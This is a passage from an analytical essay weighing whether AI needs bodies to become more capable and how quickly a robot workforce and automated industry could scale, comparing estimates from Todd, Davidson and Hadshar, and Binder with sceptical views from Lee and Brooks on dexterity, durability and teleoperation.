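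Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Harnad wants words to mean something to the system that uses them, while Mollo and Millière ask only whether its internal states are about something, and say explicitly that this doesn't amount to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what their kind of grounding achieves if it doesn't produce understanding. Cojocariu (2026) makes a more radical objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that a theory of grounding is just more language, and that a description is not a connection to the world. That is true of every theory, and it doesn't prevent a theory from being correct.

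The first complaint matters more for AI capability. If Mollo and Millière are right, a model's words could refer to uranium even if the model reasons about uranium very badly. Their argument removes one reason to expect text-trained models to fail, but it isn't evidence that those models will succeed.

### Learning from other people's experience

One reason to think AI can become more capable without a body is the size of the human record. People have been writing down what they saw and did for thousands of years, and filming it for more than a century. A model that learns from this record gets some of the benefits of having a body second-hand. *The cave allegory revisited*, a post on an AI safety forum, adapts Plato's image of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. It compares GPT to a blind listener in a deeper cave who hears the prisoners talking, tries to predict the next syllable,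 and still learns a great deal.

Mollo and Millière imagine an extreme case in which millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make. A model learns to predict each few seconds of the recordings from what came before, so it has an enormous amount of sensory detail without ever touching anything. The two argue that this model differs from a text-trained model only in degree, in that its recordings contain far more information about the world. Chalmers thinks the format of the information matters little. He would expect a powerful text-only model that received all the image data as text to answer written questions about as well as a model that receives the images.

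The implant would also record the motor commands that Held and Hein's passive kittens lacked. But a recording cannot show the learner what would happen if it tried a different action.

Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict that people who took the drug are more likely to die. But the drug may not be causing the deaths, and the usual way to find out is to give it to patients chosen at random. Learning physical skills from videos raises a related problem. Experienced cooks rarely drop eggs, so videos of them contain few examples of how to recover from a beginner's mistakes.

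This weakness is partly offset because people write up their experiments. A model can learn what a drug does by reading the results of a randomised trial, without treating anyone. It might also combine findings that no single person had read together. But it can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Learning by acting without a body

Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is using up the best human data, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. An AI trained only on human thought, they argue, would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

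Silver and Sutton want AI to learn mainly from its own actions and their results, and much of this learning needs no robotic hardware. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans and generated another hundred million by interacting with proof-checking software. Coding agents run their programs and see what happens, and other agents operate a computer through the same interface as a person. All of these environments respond to the agent's actions, which a recording can't do.

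They also want rewards to depend on results. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will taste, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. If an AI learns only from the expert's ratings, it cannot discover a good recipe that the expert would dismiss. The ratings that Mollo and Millière rely on in their argument are often predictions like the expert's. Both pairs could still be right, because ratings that favour true answers might be enough for a model's words to refer to things while still limiting the model to what the raters can appreciate.

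The idea that AI can interact with its surroundings without a body is older than language models. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) listed situatedness and embodiment as separate cornerstones of his approach. Situatedness means responding to one's current surroundings. Etzioni (1993) replied in *Intelligence without Robots*, in effect keeping situatedness but dropping embodiment. He argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that operating systems and databases were real environments where experiments cost less. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described a software agent whose "effectors" included email and commands for manipulating files, and whose sensors included early internet search tools.

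Some evidence for embodiment may instead be evidence for interaction. The active kittens in Held and Hein's experiment moved their own bodies, but they also controlled what they saw, and a software agent can have that kind of control.

Harnad replies that mathematics and computation manipulate symbols according to their shapes, so a system that learns from proofs and code still only relates symbols to other symbols. He thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot might connect its words to the things they refer to. His objection is weakest for things that exist inside computers. An agent that finds, opens and deletes files can recognise and manipulate what the word "file" refers to, which is close to Harnad's test. The objection is stronger for words like "apple" or "heavy", which nobody could define in terms of file operations.

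Virtual worlds extend the range of words an agent could learn by acting. Mollo and Millière describe an agent that explored a simulated three-dimensional space, was told an unfamiliar object's name (such as "dax") once, and then followed instructions to pick it up. They count the word as grounded, but only relative to the virtual world, where a simulated apple has whatever weight and texture its programmers gave it.

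Brooks's supporters could also say that software leaves out the hard part. Etzioni saw an advantage in software agents avoiding the "thorny but peripheral" problems of the physical world, but for Brooks, reasoning is built on perception and movement. Silver and Sutton, who share some of this concern, concede that earlier systems mastered games in simulation without progressing to open-ended real problems. They also say AI needs real-world data to overturn mistaken ideas about the world.

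They therefore expect scientific agents to monitor environmental sensors, operate telescopes and control robotic arms in laboratories. An agent that controls a laboratory arm and sees the results has a body while it is connected, so their position on science is closer to embodiment than their examples from mathematics suggest, although the agent needs only temporary use of the arm.

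## The case that a large robot workforce could be built within years

An AI that uses a laboratory robot arm for an afternoon needs very little hardware. Taking over the work of miners, builders and factory workers would require vastly more, and manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Some researchers nonetheless calculate that industry could produce tens of millions of robots, or even billions, within a few years of AI being able to control a robot about as well as a person controls their own body. They assume AI will reach that point and estimate how quickly industry could then build the robots.

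### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the simplest of these calculations in January 2025. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025), he started from the 90 million or so cars that the world makes each year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If every car factory switched to robots and lost half its capacity in the change, the yearly output would be:

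90 million × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. As a precedent, he cites the Second World War, when car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years.

The main weakness of the estimate is that it measures production by weight. Eighty kilograms of robot contains far more motors and joints than eighty kilograms of car, so factories could run short of parts or machine time long before they ran short of metal. When readers raised this, Todd agreed that he should perhaps have halved his answer, but said he was only aiming for the right order of magnitude. He gave a similar reply to people who said the world would still want cars, since converting half the factories would still give about half a billion robots a year. That reply is fair for problems that would only halve production,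 but a shortage of one component could reduce it by much more.

Companies would convert their factories only if they could sell robots in such numbers, so the price matters. Todd started with a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumed that the cost falls by 20 percent every time production doubles, as it did for solar panels. Ten doublings would raise production to about 10 million a year and cut the cost to roughly $10,000. He thinks a humanoid might eventually cost $1,000 because it contains so much less material than a car, but he doubles that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. Prices have so far fallen faster than he projected. The average humanoid now costs just under $30,000, although that includes small models.

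Todd then works out what an hour of robot labour would cost if the machine ran day and night for three years.

| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance, at a third of the purchase price each year | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity, at 0.3 kilowatts | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running the AI, after six years of falling prices | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | about $0.80 | about $0.20 |

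The cost of running the AI would change most. Todd estimated that it might start at $10 an hour, more than ten times all the other listed costs combined, and assumed that it would fall by two-thirds every year. Until it had fallen a long way, robots would be cheaper than human workers in rich countries but not in poor ones.

One reader thought the maintenance figure was far too low, because a car that ran for 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need new engines and transmissions. The reader estimated maintenance at about 220 percent of the purchase price each year, compared with Todd's 33 percent. That would raise the cost of the $10,000 robot to about $2.90 an hour, which is still a small fraction of a typical wage in a rich country. The conclusion that robot labour would be cheap therefore holds even if the hardware cost estimates contain large errors. It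 depends more on the assumption that the robot works as fast and as well as a person.

Without the car factories, Todd expects the build-up to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, so an industry that doubled its output every year would need 17 years. Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, which would cut the time to eight and a half years, but few industries keep up that pace once they are large. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the build-up two to ten times faster than any in history, because it could manage factory construction and the first robots could help with the building.

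Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, compared Todd's estimate with wartime aircraft production. By his reading of the figures, output of combat aircraft rose tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that a world which treated humanoids as the key to winning a war could raise production from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. That requires a tenfold increase every year, and Todd replied that wartime industry never quite managed it. Two years of tenfold growth followed by yearly doubling would be closer to the record Kokotajlo described, and at that pace production would take about 12 years to reach a billion a year. Kokotajlo thought a single year might be enough if superintelligent AI directed everything and governments waived their rules, though no historical case can test that guess.

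### How long machines take to copy themselves

Converting the car industry would be a one-off gain. Growth after that depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more of themselves. If they need no human workers, each generation of machines adds to the workforce that builds the next, and output can grow faster and faster. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, they estimate how long the world's robots and other machines would take to double in number. They expect AI to direct human workers first, but their doubling times apply to the later stage, when robots do the manual work themselves.

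One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume that good direction from AI would make it twice as productive per hour as an average worker. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. If all robot earnings went into making more robots, the number of robots would double every five months.

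Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast. The $100,000 price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to spread that cost over about ten years of production. Doubling the number of robots every year requires a whole new set of factories each year, so each robot's price has to cover about ten times as much of the factory cost. With a doubling time of two years, it has to cover five times as much. A robot also earns about five times as much in two years as in five months, so its earnings would roughly cover the higher cost. (Davidson and Hadshar write six times, but 24 months is 4.8 times five months.) Companies also pay more to build in a hurry. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because human planning and design may account for half the cost of making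 a robot today, and AI would do that work very cheaply.

Forethought's other method, which it trusts more, uses data on factories instead of robots. In 2022 US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all that added value had been new buildings and equipment, it would have matched the existing stock in about two years. Forethought mistakenly gives both figures in billions instead of trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of the official statistics, lists $5.464 trillion of fixed assets in manufacturing for 2022, and Opportimes (2026) quotes a Commerce Department figure of $2.650 trillion for value added. The error doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio.

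Davidson and Hadshar also adjust the two-year doubling time, which leaves out the time needed to build factories and the cost of labour. Automated plants could run all night, which they think would offset the labour cost. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they again arrive at a year or less.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Each method gives a year only after Davidson and Hadshar apply large corrections, which they estimated by judgement. They describe the likely real-world result more loosely, as "on the order of a few years". The manufacturing figures also leave out the mines, railways and power stations that supply the factories. Those would have to double too, and a power station needs far more capital per dollar of yearly output than a typical factory.

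Both methods also assume that all of the machines' output goes into further growth. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the note, a co-author points out that today's economy reinvests only about 20 percent of its output and consumes the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, for example five years instead of one.

Later doublings could be quicker than the first. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number will grow twice as fast. In most of the industries for which they found data, production had to double between one and ten times before the cost halved. The figure for the economy as a whole was three, almost exactly what Todd's 20 percent fall in cost per doubling implies. For robots, they expect it to take between one and five doublings. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes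 a year, then the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years.

Growth can't speed up like this forever. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that complex machines could double in days or weeks at the fastest, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also extend the learning curve to the point where robots would use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would support about 100 trillion of them. By then, the doubling time would be a few days on the slowest curve they consider and less than a second on the fastest. Since the method allows such an implausibly short doubling time, it is not very useful that far ahead. It is more believable for the first several doublings, because many industries have been through that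 many.

### Counting what industries buy from one another

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has tried to replace these rough ratios with data on the whole supply chain. His 2026 series begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which uses input-output tables, government statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, a table might show how much electricity smelters use for each dollar of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into each dollar of aircraft. Companion tables record the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

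The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. In a simplified form with one rate of wear for everything, the calculation solves this equation:

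x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the part that industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into machines. B records the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so Bx is the economy's whole stock of capital. A fraction d of this stock wears out every year. The economy replaces that fraction and uses all remaining output to grow the stock at the rate g, leaving nothing for consumers. The solution is the highest g that every industry can sustain at once, together with the mix of industries that achieves it.

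An invented economy with two industries, one producing materials and the other machines, shows how this works. Each machine contains half a unit of materials, so materials output is half of machine output. It takes one machine to produce one unit of materials a year, and half a machine to produce one machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose this economy produces 100 machines a year. Making them requires 50 units of materials. Producing those materials takes 50 machines, and the machine industry uses another 50, so the total stock is 100 machines. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones and 90 add to the stock, so g is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9. If new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), which is 0.77 years, or about nine months.

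Now suppose both industries need twice as many machines for the same output. It then takes 200 machines to make 100 new ones a year, and 20 of those replace worn-out machines. The other 80 make the stock grow at a rate of 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4 a year, so the doubling time rises to about 21 months. That is more than twice the earlier time because more of the new machines go to replacing worn-out ones.

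*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for 398 US industries, using their production methods in 2017. It adds an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres, because automated factories would have to buy robots and computing instead of hiring workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces work worth $30 an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate was five months because they used a much higher robot price, with a similar value of work.

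For computing, the calculation assumes that the human brain performs about a quadrillion operations per second, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If the estimate is right, one eight-chip server could do the thinking of about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Those people would cost nearly $8 million a year at $30 an hour, so the server would pay for itself within three weeks.

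The table gives yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. Each row adds a cost or delay to the row above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run the hours they do now | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
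| Time to build and install | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The cost of robots and computing barely slows growth. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy in the second row would still double in 1.5 to 2.1 years. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent, while construction makes up nearly 20 percent and machinery 17 percent. A short payback time shows that companies would want to buy robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast the economy could double, because most of the effort goes into the buildings and machines that the robots work with.

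The largest deduction in the table is consumption, which roughly halves the growth rate. Consumption is a choice rather than a physical limit, and nobody knows how much people, companies or governments would choose to consume. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

Binder regards these rates as conservative because they hold production methods fixed. Manufacturers in 2017 had good reason to save labour and to buy machines that last for decades. They also paid for offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that robots don't need. In an economy that doubles every year, a cheap machine that lasts five years may be a better buy than an expensive one that lasts thirty. Later in the series, Binder allows for such changes, and for older methods that used more workers and less equipment, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.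 That estimate depends on much less certain assumptions than the table does, including guesses about how cheaply engineers could build equipment that didn't have to last.

### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output today and would have to reach about 17 percent. Until then, a shortage of machine tools would slow growth in the rest of the economy, even with unlimited free labour.

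Binder modelled this change industry by industry, with consumption held at its present level so that nobody becomes poorer. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries, and he uses them as a measure of the whole economy. Their output doubles in 2.4 years if plants run day and night, and in 4.3 years if they keep their present hours. These figures assume that new plants start work immediately. With more realistic building times, the 2.4 years becomes about four. The next doubling takes roughly two more years, since by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs.

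In the model, there are more than 20 million robots after about four years, and hundreds of millions after eight if the plants run day and night. A robot that works around the clock works as many hours as about four full-time workers, so 20 million robots could replace roughly 80 million people if they were as skilled and fast as the people they replaced.

Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year within five years is far larger than Binder's. Todd estimates how many robots all the world's car factories could produce. In Binder's model, which covers only the United States, robots are built only as fast as the economy can supply other equipment for them to use. Adding robots to a steel mill, for example, does not help much if the mill has no spare furnaces.

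The model also suggests that converting existing factories would speed up general growth by a few months at most, because most of the country's buildings and equipment are either in use by people who want to keep them or, like housing, unsuitable for industry. Converting car plants could still greatly increase the number of robots, which is what Todd was estimating, but it would add little to the supply of electricity or steel.

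### Chips, building time and raw materials

Some readers of Binder's series expected chips to be the main obstacle. One argued that the chip industry is so complex and slow to expand that extra money might not make it grow fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He also said the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip plants at the same time. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that one of the broad industry categories he used could hide a bottleneck.

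That last concession matters because an input-output model measures inputs in dollars and assumes that an industry which doubles its inputs will double its output. If the most advanced chip plants all depended on one type of machine that a single supplier could make only slowly, the model would not capture that bottleneck. Another reader suggested that AI might be able to use older types of chip that are easier to make, but the input-output figures can't show whether that would work. The test in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much shows that expensive chips would be tolerable, but not what would happen if nobody could buy enough of them at any price.

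Binder addresses construction delays more fully. A delay does more harm in a fast-growing economy because the capital tied up could have produced more in the meantime. If the economy doubles every ten months, it doubles more than twice during a two-year project. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and robots could work on a site day and night. On average, capital is tied up for only about half the construction time, because some materials arrive on the first day and others near the end. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also tests a bad case in which buildings take an average of two years to become useful and equipment takes six months. The growth rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the economy still doubles every 18 months.

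Binder notes that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so metals could become much more expensive to mine without slowing the rest of the economy very much. As miners use up the best deposits of copper, nickel, lead and zinc, they would need two to three times as much equipment for each tonne. Together with a smaller increase for iron and other ores, this lowers the growth rate by about 0.02. Energy is a more serious problem. Building enough capital to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. With plants running day and night, an economy powered by fossil fuels could grow at 0.79 a year, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little, so the solar figure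 is probably too high.

### Who would want all this output

Another objection is that growth should slow to match consumer demand. Companies make things because somebody wants to buy them, and an economy that doubled every year would soon produce more cars than anyone could drive.

There would probably be enough demand for the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or more than three doublings, before counting anything new that people might want. Most of the output during those years would be machines and factories, bought by other companies that want to expand.

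After that, growth would need a different motive, and Binder expects competition to supply it. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first would have about twice the output of the second, and could use it to make weapons. That gives governments a reason to keep building after their citizens have enough. But the input-output tables provide no evidence that governments would behave this way.

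Binder similarly argues that if one country banned the robots, production would move elsewhere, and any country that allowed them would be much richer within a few years. He accepts that regulation and the time companies need to adopt new technology would delay the explosion, but doesn't think they would prevent it. His argument sets no upper limit on this delay, so it is compatible with a long one. He also expects the few tasks that are hard to automate to be only a limited obstacle.

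A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which describes the usual forecast of slow growth as implicitly a prediction that full automation won't happen, and allows that the prediction may be right. The calculations are therefore useful mainly against people who accept that machines will be able to do all physical work but still expect the economy to grow at its usual pace.

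Binder gives two arguments for this part of the case. The first is that an AI that can do every remote job a person can must already be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects behave and controlling things in real time, which are the skills it needs to operate a robot. The second is that the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-part hook that has no sense of touch. These examples show that a crude hand can do skilled work when a human brain controls it. But a person using a hook has had years of practice with a body, and remote jobs may not teach an AI the same skills.

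## The case that replacing human hands will take decades

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do whatever a manual worker does. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks such machines are a long way off. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he and Ajeya Cotra compare their forecasts for self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

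Neither forecast comes from a model, and Lee calls his an intuition. The forecasts differ partly because Cotra won't rule out that superintelligent AI would skip humanoids and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, while Lee expects any such technology to take decades. They are closer on software. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough for self-sufficiency within 10 years, but he expects it to be short of usable bodies.

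### Why working robots spread slowly

Six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that repairs, upkeep and thin profit margins all played a part.

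Driverless taxis have taken even longer. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), an article in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Waymo was operating in 11 cities by 2026. Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly a decade earlier, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Lee expects a similar wait for humanoids. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies after somebody builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person.

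These cases are good evidence about how long new machines take to spread when human engineers do the work and the profits are modest. They are weaker evidence about how long it would take if AI could do the engineering and governments or companies badly wanted the robots. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a chip factory would pay much better than delivering lunch. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff would save their salaries but might not increase the factory's output.

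His point about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is useless to most employers, however well it moves. Understanding AI reports that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can carry things for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down. That means it can work between a third and 60 percent of the time, while Todd's cost estimates assume robots work day and night for three years. The G1 is a cheap model, and sturdier robots may do better.

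A few of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to collapse when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. A superhuman engineer might have designed a better leg, but some faults appear only after long use, and nobody can find those quickly just by thinking.

Lee also doubts that many employers will want humanoids. For most tasks, a simpler and tougher machine can already do 90 percent of the work if a person puts a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job this way and hire someone for the rest. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind, even if they had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Humanoid shipments have almost quadrupled in a year, but most buyers want the robots for research, shows or data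 collection.

### What a hand can feel

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies were training humanoids on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure planned to teach their robots manual skills mainly from videos of people at work, but people rely heavily on touch, which videos don't record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, and others detect texture or the stretching of the skin. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

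Brooks illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long to light it.

The videos show how badly a sudden loss of touch affects someone who has always had it, but not how well she might have done with practice, or how well a machine that had never relied on touch could do. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and find the right object by feel.

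Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already worked out how to capture them. Telephone engineers, for example, had found out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and even a million videos of people opening jars would not measure how hard they squeezed.

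Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists that humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

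Brooks's view was soon tested. His essay praised a list of 15 chores that his colleague Benjie Holson had set for humanoids, such as spreading peanut butter and unlocking a door with a key. Holson thought the hardest might take 18 months. Within months, the start-up Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had simple grippers and no force sensors. Their software judged force from wrist-camera images of how objects bent or squashed. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" cameras and simple grippers, and he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

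Cameras can therefore replace touch in more tasks than Brooks's argument suggests, but the robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a human on almost every task. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any task on the list.

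Brooks also warns that walking humanoids are dangerous. They keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and if they fall anyway, the legs can hit a bystander hard. Full-size robots are much more dangerous than small models, which seem safe. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so it needs about eight times the energy to move in the same way. It also falls from twice the height, so gravity alone gives it about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

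That is a serious problem for robots meant to help old people out of bed. It matters much less in a factory, where wheels or a fence would solve it, and it wouldn't matter at all to a self-sufficient AI after every human had died.

### Are bodies or control software the obstacle?

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their control software isn't good enough. The roboticist Russ Tedrake agrees. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), he says current hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on the Atlas humanoid at Boston Dynamics, thinks useful humanoids will also need to control force directly. Most current control models learn only where to move the robot's parts. A heavy, stiff robot that controls only its position has to move slowly near anything fragile, which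 is partly why Atlas moves gracefully across an empty floor but sluggishly when it picks up car parts.

Few businesses use teleoperated robots for ordinary manual work, which suggests that robot bodies aren't yet good enough. If they were, teleoperation should be a big business, because plenty of people in poor countries would accept low wages to work remotely in rich ones, and a humanoid costs about $30,000. ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* does mention robots in a Japanese shop that workers in the Philippines control, and several warehouse-robot companies have people standing by to take over when the software gets stuck.

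Binder's examples of remote manipulators don't contradict this. They come from places such as radioactive rooms and the seabed, and he says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so they don't show that such work is quick or cheap. People also draw opposite conclusions from teleoperated robots. In the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant argues that because capable, affordable ones exist, only the software is missing, while others blame the cost and fragility of the hardware.

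*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bare human hands with several ways of controlling a pair of robot arms on ten household tasks, with 40 attempts at each. Folding a towel took 22 seconds by hand, 234 seconds with virtual-reality controls, and 157 seconds with the best system, which used AI to steer the operator away from mistakes. Across all ten tasks, the best system took about 4 to 9 times as long as bare hands, and virtual reality took 6 to 17 times as long. The virtual-reality operators also failed in almost a quarter of their attempts.

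On these figures, even a skilled person controlling a typical pair of robot arms works far more slowly than someone using their own hands. But the operator sees the scene through cameras, feels little or nothing, and has to use awkward controls. In *DexDirect* (2026), people who guided the robot's arm directly with their own hands finished five tasks 1.8 to 4.8 times faster than people using a remote-control system, and collected about three times as many successful demonstrations in the same time. Much of the delay therefore comes from the connection between person and machine. An AI wouldn't have that problem, because it can send commands straight to the motors, but it would still have to rely on the robot's sensors.

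Other results also suggest that the delay isn't fixed. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), an exercise with eye-surgery instruments took 111 seconds by remote control and 37 by hand, but the gap shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt. An expert in *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) took only about a sixth longer to scan a patient through a robot than directly. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that an expert operating the Astribot robot was 28 percent slower than a person working by hand on a tabletop task, and 41 percent slower at sorting objects into drawers. These are only two tasks, and the robot's developers, who wrote the paper, chose them.

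How well people can teleoperate a robot isn't an upper limit on what it can do either. In *SLIM* (2025), a trained control program was faster and more accurate than people teleoperating the same four-legged robot with an arm.

Some evidence also supports Binder's view that crude hands are enough. In *YUBI* (Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues, 2026), 363 people held a two-fingered gripper in each hand and used them for 1,300 tasks, including folding clothes, inserting parts and tightening nuts and bolts. However, their own fingers moved the jaws, so they could feel what they were gripping. In *Soft Everting Prosthetic Hand and Comparison with Existing Body-Powered Terminal Devices* (2025), users moved 14.2 blocks a minute with a hook and 12.2 with a hand-shaped prosthesis, a difference that could easily be chance. A hook may be no worse than an artificial hand, but that comparison doesn't show how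 close a hook comes to a real hand.

The rarity of teleoperation is therefore weaker evidence against robot bodies than it appears. If remote control makes a job take five times as long, an operator paid $3 an hour costs $15 for work a person could do by hand in an hour, and the robot costs extra. An AI controlling the same robot at the same speed would eliminate that wage, so the job could be worth automating even though it was never worth doing remotely. Lee's case against current bodies is much stronger on overheating and breakdowns, which would affect the robot equally whether a person or an AI controlled it.

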